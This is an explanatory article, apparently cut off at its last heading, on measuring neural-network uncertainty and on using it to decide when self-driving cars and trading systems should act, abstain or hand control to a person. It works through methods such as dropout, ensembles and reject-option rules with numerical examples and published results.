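# Using model uncertainty to make safer decisions in self-driving cars and algorithmic trading

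## What does it mean for a model to be unsure, and how is that measured?

Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that studies how much to trust a model's predictions. Most of this work concerns neural networks, which take an input, such as a camera image or a table of recent prices, and return a prediction, such as a pedestrian ahead or a 0.2 per cent fall in price by noon. An uncertainty estimate is a second number returned with the prediction, which other software or a person can use to decide whether to act on the prediction, and how strongly. Statisticians have put error bars on forecasts for generations, but most deep neural networks don't provide them. The field grew quickly from about 2016, when these networks had begun to move from the laboratory into machines that can do harm.

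In his 2016 doctoral thesis, Yarin Gal discussed both self-driving cars and high-frequency trading systems. In May 2016 an assisted-driving system had its first fatal crash, after its vision component failed to distinguish the white side of a turning trailer from the bright sky. Sound driving rules, such as not steering left when there is a cyclist on the left, can still fail if the vision component gives them a wrong description of the scene. High-frequency trading systems send orders without human intervention, and Gal feared that one unusual order could cause a calamity. Engineers can't prove before launch that a learned model will do what it should, as they can for a program with hand-written rules.

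He proposed three simple remedies. A vision component that is highly uncertain about which part of the scene is sky and which is trailer could alert the driver to take over. A critical system could pass uncertain cases to a person. A fast, simple model could handle most inputs and call a slower, better model for the rest.

All of this works only if the uncertainty estimate is high when the model is wrong. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) opens with the same crash and suggests that the car would likely have avoided disaster if its vision system had assigned high uncertainty to the error. The paper's experiments measure uncertainty on photographs of streets and rooms, but they don't show that the estimate would have been high for the trailer.

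### Noise, ignorance and the words around them

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses weather forecasting to separate two sources of uncertainty. A forecaster can be quite certain that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, or she can estimate it at 20 per cent from very little data.

Noise uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, comes from randomness or measurement noise in the data, and more examples of the same kind do not remove it. An over-exposed camera image has it, and so does the price of a share one minute from now, which depends on orders that nobody has sent yet. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from what the model has not learned, so more or better data could reduce it. A horse-drawn cart on a motorway would raise it in a car whose training images contained no carts, and a share that listed last month would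 raise it in a trading model.

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is not fixed. Gal himself pointed out that a better camera reduces the noise in an image. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the split a modelling convention, because giving the model another input may let it learn variation that used to count as noise. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that the source of the uncertainty might not matter at all for a system that must act now whatever happens. It matters when the system has other options, such as waiting for a better view or collecting more data.

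Confidence here means any number a system reports for how likely its prediction is to be right, such as 0.9 for a pedestrian or 0.7 for a price rise. Calibration is how closely those numbers match how often the predictions are right. A detector is calibrated at 0.9 if nine in ten of the detections it reports at that confidence are real pedestrians. If a trading model gives a price rise 0.7 on 100 days and the price rises on only 52 of them, the model is not calibrated at that level. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a market that rises on 53 per cent of days, a forecaster who reports 0.53 every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help a trader tell which days are more likely to bring a rise.

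Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. For example, a car trained in desert sun may have to drive in snow, or a trading model fitted to calm years may have to trade during a crash. Such shifts are common in both driving and trading, and people most want a model's uncertainty to rise when they happen.

An uncertainty estimate still has to lead to an action. Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020), two engineers from the German car industry, complained in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* that researchers kept citing safety as the reason for measuring uncertainty without explaining the connection. Their own account borrows from how car makers handle hardware faults. Engineers list the faults that matter, build a detector for each, and design what happens when the detector fires. The list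 has to be fine-grained, since mistaking a pedestrian for a car is a different fault from placing a bounding box five degrees off. Because a fault is either present or absent, the continuous uncertainty estimate must be turned into a yes or a no.

A gate is a rule that lets a prediction trigger an action only if its uncertainty passes a test. A car might turn across traffic only when the probability of a free gap exceeds 0.999, and a trading program might send an order only when the forecast gain is more than twice its standard error. If the prediction fails the test, the system abstains and needs a fallback, such as braking for the car or holding no position for the trading program. Designing the fallback is a separate task, which Aravantinos and Schlicht would leave to the architects of the whole vehicle.

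In a car, the gate also comes late in a chain of components. A perception component finds objects in the images, a prediction component forecasts where they will move, and a third component then steers. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) argues that each component should pass on probabilities, whereas most pass on only their best guess. In the paper's example, an oncoming car is about to turn across the path of a driverless one. The perception component finds the oncoming car but misses that it is in the turning lane with its indicator flashing. If it passes on only its best guess, the later components can't correct the mistake.

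Suppose the perception component passes on a probability of 0.4 that the car is in the turning lane, and that cars in that lane turn with probability 0.9 while others turn with probability 0.05. The chance of a turn is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39, which is high enough to justify slowing down. If the perception component had passed on only its best guess, "not in the turning lane", the steering component would have used a probability of 0.05 instead.

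This was a thought experiment, and McAllister and colleagues described several obstacles. A chain of components can pass uncertainty along as a set of samples, but doing so in real time is hard. They knew of no prediction component that took uncertain objects as input, and they worried that the approximations made in each component would accumulate.

### Getting a number out of a network

The cheapest number is there already. A classifier computes one raw score a for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

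v_c = exp(a_c) / Σ_k exp(a_k)

One minus the largest of these probabilities is a crude measure of uncertainty, and the gap between the largest two is a crude measure of confidence. Both take almost no extra computation. However, Aravantinos and Schlicht explain that training pushes the network towards overconfident outputs, because the labels put all the probability on the correct class.

Softmax probabilities are even less reliable as a measure of confidence away from the training data. Suppose a model has two classes, trailer and sky, and the score for sky minus the score for trailer increases linearly with brightness. Over the training images, the difference runs from −3 to 3, and softmax gives sky a probability between 0.05 and 0.95. For a much brighter image, where the difference is 9, the probability of sky is 0.9999, although no training image supports that prediction. Other lines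 fit the training images about as well but diverge beyond them. One of these might give a difference of −4 for the same image, and so a probability of 0.02. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.51, which is a much fairer estimate. Gal sketched the same effect to warn against treating softmax output as confidence, and most of the methods below are ways of finding those other lines.

For a quantity such as a distance or a return, a network can have two outputs, a mean f(x) and a variance σ²(x). Kendall and Gal, who trace the idea to the 1990s, train both with one loss:

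L = (1/N) Σ_i [ (y_i − f(x_i))² / (2σ²(x_i)) + ½ log σ²(x_i) ]

The training data doesn't need uncertainty labels. If the network misjudges a distance by 2 metres, the loss on that example is 2.00 with a variance of 1. It drops to 1.19 with a variance of 4, because the first term shrinks, and rises to 2.32 with a variance of 100, because the logarithm grows. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so across many examples the second output learns how large the errors tend to be for similar inputs. A trading model of this type might forecast a return of 0.1 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The second output adds negligible computation when the model runs. It measures noise, but it is fitted to the training data just as the mean is, and it extrapolates no better.

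Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced in 2016, goes after model uncertainty. Dropout is a training trick: at each step the software switches off a random set of the network's units, which keeps the network from leaning too hard on any of them. Normally engineers turn it off once training ends. Gal's proposal was to leave it on, run the same input through the network T times, and collect T slightly different answers ŷ_t. For a single output his formulas are:

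E[y] ≈ (1/T) Σ_t ŷ_t

Var[y] ≈ τ⁻¹ + (1/T) Σ_t ŷ_t² − E[y]²

The first is the average answer. In the second, τ⁻¹ is a constant for the noise in the data, and the rest is the variance of the answers. If four passes put an obstacle at 20, 21, 19 and 40 metres, the mean is 25 metres and the variance is 700.5 − 625 = 75.5, which gives a standard deviation of nearly 9 metres. Without dropout, the network would have given one answer, with no spread to show that it was unsure. To measure both kinds of uncertainty, Kendall and Gal put dropout in a network that outputs a mean and a variance. The average of the T predicted variances then replaces τ⁻¹.

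The justification comes from Bayesian statistics. An ordinary network has a single setting of its weights, while a Bayesian network has a probability distribution over them and averages its predictions over all the settings that are plausible given the data. Nobody can compute that average exactly for all but the smallest networks, so random dropout masks stand in for draws from the distribution. However, McAllister and colleagues noted that approximations of this family can underestimate the variance, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that the results of faster methods often differ substantially from those of reference calculations that need more computation.

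Dropout needs no extra training if the network already uses it, but it is slow to run. The network that Kendall and Gal used took 150 milliseconds per image on a graphics card of the time, and 50 dropout passes often made it 50 times slower, or 7.5 seconds per image. A car at 30 metres a second covers 225 metres in that time, more than twice the typical range of a laser scanner. Networks with dropout only in their last few layers slow down less, since the earlier layers have to run only once.

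The same paper has the clearest early measurements of the two uncertainties. Kendall and Gal trained a network to estimate depth from single photographs, using a quarter, half or all of the training images in a data set called Make3D. They also tested it on photographs of rooms from a different data set, NYUv2.

| Training images | Test images | Noise variance | Model variance |
|---|---|---|---|
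| A quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| A quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |

This matches the theory, in which model variance falls as training data grows and rises on unfamiliar scenes, while noise variance hardly changes. The paper's second experiment, in which a network labelled the pixels of street scenes, fits the theory less well. Switching from streets to rooms raised the measure of model uncertainty almost ninefold, but it also more than doubled the measure of noise uncertainty (from 0.111 to 0.264). That increase is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that noise uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data.

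To build an ensemble, engineers train several models separately on the same task and use their disagreement as the measure of model uncertainty. The models agree where the training data determine the answer, and elsewhere they extrapolate in different ways. An ensemble of five requires five training runs, five sets of weights in memory and five passes per prediction, although the passes can run in parallel on enough hardware. A variant that needs less computation shares most of the network and duplicates only the output layers. The models can also agree on a wrong answer. If no training image showed a white trailer against a bright sky, all five might classify the trailer as sky.

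Another way to measure uncertainty is to train a second model, or a small extra output on the original model, to predict the original model's error. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) describes two versions: one estimates the loss on the current input, and the other estimates the probability that the chosen class is correct. Both need little more computation than a single pass through the model. However, an error predictor learns from errors in the available data, so it may miss new kinds of error that look different.

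The methods described so far all date from before 2020, and most are still in use. In 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg rated ensembles as the gold standard, and among the methods that need the most computation. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compares dropout with a ten-member ensemble in predicting how a bumper beam deforms. The ensemble's point predictions were more accurate, but dropout needed only one training run, and its error bands contained the true result in all five held-out simulations, though five is a small sample. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) measures uncertainty in a driverless car's detection of stop signs by the standard deviation across an ensemble, which it calls a heuristic surrogate for uncertainties that are otherwise hard to get.

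Robot builders tend to want a faster method. *ELLIPSE* (2026), a system that plans a robot's next waypoints, uses neither dropout nor ensembles because repeated passes take too long in real time. Instead, it uses an evidential network, which outputs the parameters of a distribution over answers and so gives both kinds of uncertainty in one pass. Researchers disagree about how well one-pass methods work. Gillis and Trappenberg place several in the top tier for detecting unfamiliar inputs, including Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which checks how densely the training data fill the region around a new input. But in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty came last at telling clean photographs from mildly corrupted ones. Given one of each, it assigned the higher uncertainty to the corrupted photograph 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected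 by chance.

### Splitting the total

With several ensemble members or dropout passes, a classifier's total uncertainty can be split into noise and model uncertainty. Each is measured in bits of entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 bits for an outcome that is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin. The total is the entropy of the members' averaged probabilities. The average of the members' individual entropies represents noise. The total minus this average measures how much the members disagree, which represents model uncertainty.

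total = average member entropy + disagreement

Suppose four ensemble members estimate the probability that a share will rise today. If all four give 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the total uncertainty, which is the entropy of that average, is 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so disagreement is zero. If they instead give 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01, the average and the total are the same as before, but each member's own entropy is only 0.08 bit, so the other 0.92 bit is disagreement. A gate on total uncertainty would treat the two cases alike, while a gate on disagreement would let the first through and stop the second. It could then send the second to a slower model that might resolve the disagreement.

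The pieces cannot vary freely in a small ensemble. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, worked out which pairs of values a given number of members can produce at all. Take four members, two classes, and let every member be completely certain. The votes can split only 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2, so the total can be only 0, 0.81 or 1 bit, and a disagreement of 0.3 bit is impossible. Gaps of this kind persist until the average member entropy reaches log(2)/N for N members, which is a quarter of a bit for four. The example with 0.99 and 0.01, at 0.08 bit, lies well inside the affected range. (The proof of where the gaps end covers two classes. For more than two it rests on a conjecture that their simulations support.)

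When all members of an ensemble are confident and agree, their disagreement must be smaller than their average entropy. Larger networks are more confident, so more of their predictions fall into this category. When Christensen and colleagues went from networks of 4 million parameters to networks of 41 million on small-image data sets, disagreement's share of the total uncertainty fell to about 20 per cent. Adding members raised it again. An engineer who swaps in a larger network and keeps the old threshold on disagreement will therefore probably find that more predictions pass, because the threshold no longer marks the same level of uncertainty. Some of those extra passes are justified, since the larger networks were also more accurate and better at spotting unfamiliar images.

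### Can anyone tell the two kinds apart?

The two kinds of uncertainty can be hard to separate. In 2017, Kendall and Gal noticed that each one, modelled alone, ranked pixels in much the same order as the other. Mucsányi and colleagues tested this more thoroughly, with nineteen methods and thirteen tasks, mainly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. For all twelve methods that allow the entropy split, the noise piece and the model piece had a rank correlation of at least 0.78, where 1 would mean that both sort the images in exactly the same order.

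Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are also rare in the training set, so both uncertainties ought to be high on them. Using a related formula, Mucsányi and colleagues estimate this part at 0.45 at most. They also got the correlation down to 0.15 by measuring noise with the entropy of a plain network's predictions and model uncertainty with distance from the training data. The splitting formulas therefore seem to cause more of the correlation than the photographs do.

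The paper's other results give little support for relying on a single method. At detecting the network's own errors on familiar images, most methods scored within 0.014 of plain softmax, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The distance measure was the best at detecting corrupted photographs but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones on clean photographs. It was also the only method tuned on corruptions of that exact severity, and its advantage disappeared when the severity increased by one step. On nine of the thirteen tasks, a method's rank on a smaller image set was a poor guide to its rank on ImageNet. Since rankings often didn't carry over from small photographs to large ones, it would be rash to assume that they carry over to traffic or share prices.

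In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem starts with terminology. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the average member entropy, and the uncertainty that would remain after endless further training. These are different quantities, and the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are not enough to distinguish them. Disagreement among members is only an estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove, and it can be a poor one.

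A coin toss shows how far off an estimate of reducible uncertainty can be. If every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before the first toss, the total uncertainty about that toss is 1 bit. The average entropy across those probabilities is 0.72 bit, and the remaining 0.28 bit, which comes from disagreement among them, is the estimate of how much uncertainty more tosses would remove. That estimate is right on average over the starting beliefs but can be far off for a particular coin, since more tosses will remove the whole bit if the coin has two heads and nothing if it is fair. A trading model with three weeks of prices for a new share is in roughly this position.

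Some researchers are trying to separate the two kinds of uncertainty more cleanly. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) attributes the correlation between them to computing both from the same predictions. It instead proposes training one part of the network on prediction error and another on lasting ambiguity in the labels, which substantially reduced the correlation on five benchmarks. With a related design in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), model uncertainty was higher on wrong predictions than on right ones, while noise uncertainty was about the same on both. This approach looks promising for photographs, because several people can label the same image and their disagreements reveal the ambiguity. It's hard to see what could replace those labels in a market,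 where each day's return happens only once.

Bickford Smith and colleagues prefer to define uncertainty in terms of the decision being made. Each action has a loss in each outcome, and the uncertainty is the lowest expected loss of any action under the model's probabilities. This definition gives the variance when the task is to predict a number and the loss is the squared error, and the entropy when the task is to state probabilities and the loss is logarithmic. Other losses give new measures. For example, if the probability of an obstacle is 0.01, a needless stop has a loss of 1 and a collision has a loss of 1,000, then the expected loss is 10 for driving on and 0.99 for stopping. The car should therefore stop, and its uncertainty is 0.99. A trader with the same 0.01 chance of being wrong, who loses 1 for either kind of mistake, has an uncertainty of 0.01, so the car's uncertainty is 99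 times the trader's even though the probability is the same.

As they stress, all of these figures come from the model's own beliefs, so only a check against real outcomes can show whether the figures should be trusted. A measure with weak theoretical support can still be useful in practice. In their simplest experiments, disagreement was often a coarse estimate of the uncertainty that more data would remove. Yet using disagreement to select which examples a person should label next produced more accurate models than using total entropy, even in settings where total entropy was the better estimate of that uncertainty.

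## When should a system refuse to act on its own prediction?

A gate needs a threshold, and the usual way to find one is to compare costs. The rule that Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives for classifiers is to work out the expected cost of each option from the model's probabilities and take the cheapest. Suppose again that a needless hard brake costs 1 and a collision costs 1,000, and that braking averts the collision. If p is the probability of a hazard ahead, then:

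expected cost of driving on = 1,000 × p

expected cost of braking = 1 × (1 − p)

The two are equal at p = 1/1,001, so the car should brake whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds about 0.001. In general:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

A car that brakes only when the probability of a hazard exceeds 0.5 uses a threshold 500 times too high. A trader's threshold is usually much closer to 0.5. If a position gains or loses 1, fees cost 0.1, and p is the probability of being right, trading is profitable on average when p − (1 − p) > 0.1, or p > 0.55.

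When the probability threshold for braking is very low, a small error in the estimated hazard probability can add a large expected loss. Suppose driving into a hazard has a loss of 1,000 and braking has a loss of 1, so the car brakes only when the estimated hazard probability exceeds 0.001. If the model estimates 0.0005 when the true probability is 0.005, the car drives on, with an expected loss of 5 instead of the 1 from braking. If the model estimates 0.005 when the true probability is 0.0005, the car brakes, with a loss of 1 instead of the expected 0.5 from driving on. Underestimating the probability by a factor of ten therefore adds 4 to the expected loss, while overestimating it by the same factor adds 0.5, which is a reason to prefer models that err towards overestimating risk.

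Checking whether such small probabilities are right also takes a lot of data. If hazards occurred in one of every 1,000 moments that looked a certain way, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 3,000 of them. An engineer therefore needs about 3,000 uneventful moments to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below the braking threshold. A fleet can record that many moments of empty motorway in an afternoon, but not 3,000 examples of a rare scene, such as a white trailer turning across the road against a bright sky.

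### Adding the option to abstain

Abstaining can be treated as one more option with a cost of its own. The idea comes from machines that read printed characters, for which Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. In 1970 he published the version that most later work uses. If an error costs 1 and abstaining costs c, the system should abstain when its highest class probability is too low:

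abstain if max_k P(k | x) < 1 − c

If an error has a loss of 1, acting on the most likely class has an expected loss of one minus that class's probability. The system abstains when this is greater than c, the loss from abstaining. If c is 0.2 and a network gives 0.6 to pedestrian, 0.3 to cyclist and 0.1 to signpost, acting on "pedestrian" has an expected loss of 0.4, so the system abstains. With two classes, the highest probability is always at least 0.5, so the system never abstains if c is greater than 0.5.

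This version treats all errors alike, which is a poor fit for driving. If the network gives 0.99 to shadow and 0.01 to pedestrian, the highest probability easily passes a threshold of 0.8, and the car drives on at an expected cost of 10. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the general rule, which handles unequal costs:

r(x) = min_a Σ_y P(y | x) × cost(a, y), and abstain if r(x) > c

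Of the actions available without abstaining, braking has the lowest expected loss for the possible shadow, at 0.99. If abstaining means easing off the accelerator for a moment, with a loss of 0.2, the system should abstain.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single threshold gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections only if the estimated probabilities are correct. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class. If a network is overconfident about sky but not about trailers, for example, an engineer can set the threshold for sky at 0.99 and leave the one for trailers at 0.9.

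Many engineers would rather not set a penalty for abstaining. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of having to set one for disengaging an autopilot. Engineers can instead fix the error rate and have the system act as often as possible within it, or fix how often the system acts and minimize its errors. Franc and colleagues proved that when the true probabilities are known, both approaches lead to a threshold on r(x), with a weighted coin toss for cases exactly at the threshold. Setting an error target therefore implicitly sets a penalty for abstaining.

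### Errors against acceptance

Selective prediction is the study of models that may abstain. If g(x) is 1 when the gate lets a prediction through and 0 when it doesn't, two numbers describe the result:

acceptance rate = E[g(x)]

error among accepted cases = E[loss × g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Raising the confidence threshold for acting on a prediction usually lowers both coverage (the fraction of predictions the system accepts) and the average loss on accepted predictions. Plotting one against the other gives a trade-off curve. *SelectiveNet* (2019) applies the same definitions to regression, where the loss might be the squared error of a return forecast.

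*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) shows that a system can avoid all errors on the cases it accepts in an idealised setting, where the labels contain no noise and one of the candidate models is perfect. The strategy keeps every candidate that fits all the training data and accepts a new case only if all of these candidates agree on it. The perfect model is among them, so an accepted prediction is never wrong. No other strategy with zero error can accept more cases. With a finite list of candidates, the guaranteed upper limit on the share of rejected cases shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples.

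With an infinite list of candidate models, the guarantee can fail. Even for classifiers that separate two classes with a straight line, El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed data on which any learner required to make zero errors must reject every input. Refusing to act when an ensemble disagrees resembles the unanimity rule, but an ensemble of five contains only five of the models that fit the data, and there is no reason to think that one of them is perfect. In a market, no model can be perfect because the same inputs can precede a rise or a fall.

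Geifman and El-Yaniv worked with ordinary trained networks and accepted some error. Their procedure sorts a set of labelled images by confidence, tries a threshold in the middle and counts the errors among the accepted images. For k errors in n accepted images, it then solves this equation for b, an upper limit on the true error rate:

Σ_{j=0..k} C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ

δ is the permitted chance that the limit is wrong. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^n = δ, which gave the earlier figure of 3,000 uneventful moments. If b is below the target, the procedure tries a lower threshold; otherwise, it tries a higher one. About 15 steps are enough for 25,000 images, and δ is small enough at each step to keep the total chance of failure at 0.1 per cent.

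The table gives their results for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on about 25,000 other ImageNet photographs. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the error rate among only the images that the looser gate added.

| Target error | Acceptance rate | Error among accepted images | Error among images added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25.9% | 1.6% | – |
| 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% | 8% |
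| 10% | 65.0% | 9.9% | 25% |
| 15% | 76.8% | 14.8% | 42% |
| 20% | 86.8% | 19.6% | 56% |
| 25% | 96.1% | 24.5% | 70% |

The procedure met every target, but an error target limits only the average error rate, so low error on easy cases can offset high error on hard ones. When the engineer relaxes the target from 5 to 10 per cent, a quarter of the newly accepted predictions are wrong. By Chow's rule, accepting them makes sense only if abstaining is at least a quarter as bad as making an error. For a car whose errors can kill, the last column is more useful. The error limits hold only while new images resemble the labelled ones.

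All these results use the highest softmax probability as the measure of confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which gave nearly the same curve of error against acceptance rate on two collections of small images. On ImageNet, dropout did much worse, with an error of more than 20 per cent at an acceptance rate of 60 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for softmax. They point out that deciding which predictions to accept only requires ranking them well by confidence, so softmax can do well even if its values are poor probabilities.

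*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far such rankings fall short of a perfect one, which would put every correct prediction ahead of every wrong one. If a model is right on a share *a* of all cases, a perfect ranking would let the gate accept any share up to *a* without an error, and the accuracy at a higher acceptance rate *c* would be *a*/*c*. The last row of the table implies that ResNet-50 was right on at least 72 per cent of the images. With a perfect ranking, the gate could have accepted that 72 per cent with no errors, while the softmax ranking has an error of 10 to 15 per cent at the same acceptance rate.

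Rabanser and Papernot attribute the shortfall to five sources: noise in the labels, a model too weak for the task, bad ranking, small samples, and a remainder that covers imperfect training and distribution shift. Engineers often try to improve a gate by calibrating the model's confidence scores, but this does little to improve the ranking. Suppose calibration turns scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 into 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55. The new scores may match the model's actual accuracy much better, but a gate that accepts the top half still accepts the same two cases, as it would after any adjustment that preserves the order.

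Temperature scaling, the most common adjustment, divides all the raw scores by one constant, which can reorder a few cases when there are three or more classes. When Rabanser and Papernot tested it on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, it improved calibration for all three networks but left the shortfall almost unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the shortfall most, because averaging several models changes the order of the cases. Some calibration methods make a gate worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives every score within a range the same value, so a gate can only choose among those cases at random.

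Whether calibration or ranking matters more depends on the rule for deciding when to act. A car that brakes when the probability of a hazard exceeds 0.001 needs calibrated probabilities because it compares them with a fixed threshold. Ranking is enough for a trader who acts each morning on the ten most confident of 200 forecasts. If the trader can also stay out of the market, calibration matters too, because even correctly ranked forecasts can all be bad bets.

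### Rules that don't rely on the average

An expected-cost rule averages the members of an ensemble and trusts the result. A more cautious rule picks the action that is best under the most pessimistic member:

choose the action a that minimises max_k E_k[cost(a)]

where E_k is the expectation under member k. Let five members put the probability of a hazard at 0.0002, 0.0003, 0.0004, 0.0005 and 0.0016. The average is 0.0006, so the expected-cost rule drives on. Under the fifth member, driving on costs 1.6 and braking costs about 1, so the pessimistic rule brakes. Researchers have built planners for simulated cars on this rule.

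In a market, the rule allows a trade only if every member of the ensemble forecasts a profit from it. If four members forecast returns of 0.3, 0.25, 0.2 and −0.05 per cent, the worst forecast result is a loss of 0.05 per cent for buying, a loss of 0.3 per cent for selling short and 0 for doing nothing. The trader therefore does nothing, although the average forecast is a gain of 0.175 per cent. One badly trained member can block every trade. The rule also becomes more cautious as the ensemble grows, because an extra member can raise the worst forecast loss but never lower it. An engineer who increases a car's ensemble from five members to twenty should expect the car to brake more, even if the road is no more dangerous.

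Another way to be cautious is to penalise the worst few per cent of outcomes. The usual measure is conditional value at risk, the average cost across the worst share α of outcomes. Suppose the hazard probability is 0.0005 and α is 1 per cent. Driving on has an expected cost of only 0.5, but collisions make up a twentieth of the worst 1 per cent of outcomes, so the average cost there is 50, compared with 1 for braking. A car that minimised only this measure would brake at any hazard probability above 0.00001, a hundredth of the expected-cost threshold. Designers can reduce this effect by minimising the expected cost plus a fraction of the tail cost.

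Of the two cautious rules, the pessimistic rule reacts only to model uncertainty, so it gives the same answer as the expected-cost rule when all five members agree. The tail rule stays cautious even when the predicted probability is exactly right, because a rare collision can still happen. Neither cautious rule helps if all the members give the hazard a probability of zero.

A system can also defer to a person or to a slower model. Let d be the cost of asking and h(x) the expected cost of the helper's decision on this case. Then:

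defer if r(x) > d + h(x)

If the fast model has an 8 per cent chance of error, the slow one has a 3 per cent chance, and consulting the slow one is as bad as a further 2 per cent chance of error, the fast model should defer, because the total of 5 per cent is less than 8 per cent. If the helper is a bored driver with a 10 per cent chance of error, the fast model should act on its own prediction. The helper's error rate must be measured on the cases the fast model would actually defer, which tend to be hard for the helper too. A slow model that errs on 2 per cent of all images may err on 10 per cent of the difficult ones.

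In *CARPAL* (Huang, McGill and colleagues, 2020), a person drives and software decides whether to take over. The software forecasts several paths the driver might follow over the next three seconds and scores each one for distance from obstacles and closeness to what the driver seems to intend. It also estimates the score of a backup plan. The software takes over only if the backup plan has the higher expected score and both scores have low variance. If the backup plan looks better but either variance is high, the software warns the driver instead.

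Huang and colleagues compared this with a rule that allowed intervention only when the software estimated that its forecast of the driver's path would be accurate. That rule missed many cases that needed intervention and did worse than a simple rule that assumed constant velocity and had no uncertainty estimate. A path can be hard to forecast in detail even though every likely version of it passes too close to a parked car. The decision to intervene should therefore depend on uncertainty about which action is better, and uncertainty about the forecast can be a poor substitute. The evidence is limited because the software never took control of a real car. The 30 hours of recordings also came from a careful driver, so the team had to create danger by lengthening paths by 20 per cent or adding obstacles to the images.

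If a system handed over control whenever its uncertainty briefly rose too high, control would pass back and forth many times a second. Kumari, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic AI controller that can drive with confidence*, avoided this by requiring the uncertainty to stay high for a set time before a handover. Their Bayesian network steered a car in a racing simulator that advanced in steps of 2 milliseconds. A person took over after the uncertainty had been outside the permitted range for 50 steps in a row, or 0.1 second, and the network resumed after 50 steps inside it. At the target speed of 60 miles an hour, the car travels 2.7 metres in 0.1 second. A longer wait would prevent more unnecessary handovers, but the network would steer for longer while its uncertainty was too high.

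The experiment is weak evidence that the handovers helped. A person took over at some hairpin bends on the twistier tracks, but Kumari and colleagues don't report a run without handovers for comparison, so the network might have got round those bends by itself. Their measure of uncertainty is also awkward for steering because it divides the standard deviation of the predicted steering value by the mean. On a straight road the mean is close to zero, so even a tiny spread can produce a very large uncertainty value.

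### When the source of the uncertainty changes the decision

Hüllermeier and Waegeman observed that a system that must act at once may not need to distinguish model uncertainty from noise uncertainty. Suppose all five members of one ensemble predict a 0.002 probability of a hazard, while in another ensemble four members predict 0 and one predicts 0.01. If each member is equally likely to be right, the average is 0.002 in both. If driving into a hazard has a loss of 1,000 and braking has a loss of about 1, the expected loss of driving on is 2 in both cases. A system that minimizes expected loss should therefore brake in both.

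Now suppose the car can slow slightly and look again, which adds a loss of 0.1 and reveals which member is right. In the first ensemble, the members already agree, so the second look adds no information and the car still brakes, for a total loss of 1.1. In the second, there is a 0.8 chance that the car can drive on safely and a 0.2 chance that it must brake, so the expected total loss is about 0.3. The second look is therefore worth taking only when the members disagree. The same applies to a trader who can wait for tomorrow's earnings report, provided the report bears on what the models disagree about.

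Another reason to look at the split is that high disagreement can be a sign that the averaged probability is wrong. If past records show that hazards given a probability of 0.0005 occur at a rate of 0.005 when disagreement is high, the engineer can substitute 0.005 in those cases and apply the ordinary expected-cost rule. Without such records, the system can abstain, which is a cruder response to the same suspicion. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) makes a similar distinction for share portfolios, treating high noise as a reason to scale positions down and high model uncertainty as a reason to abstain.

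Some decision makers also dislike unknown odds for their own sake, which economists call ambiguity aversion. They prefer a bet with a long record of paying off half the time to one for which two models give probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, although the average probability is 0.5 for both. The pessimistic rule is an extreme form of this preference. The drawback is that a system that keeps turning down unfamiliar bets will do worse on average whenever the averaged probabilities are right.

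### The cost of the fallback

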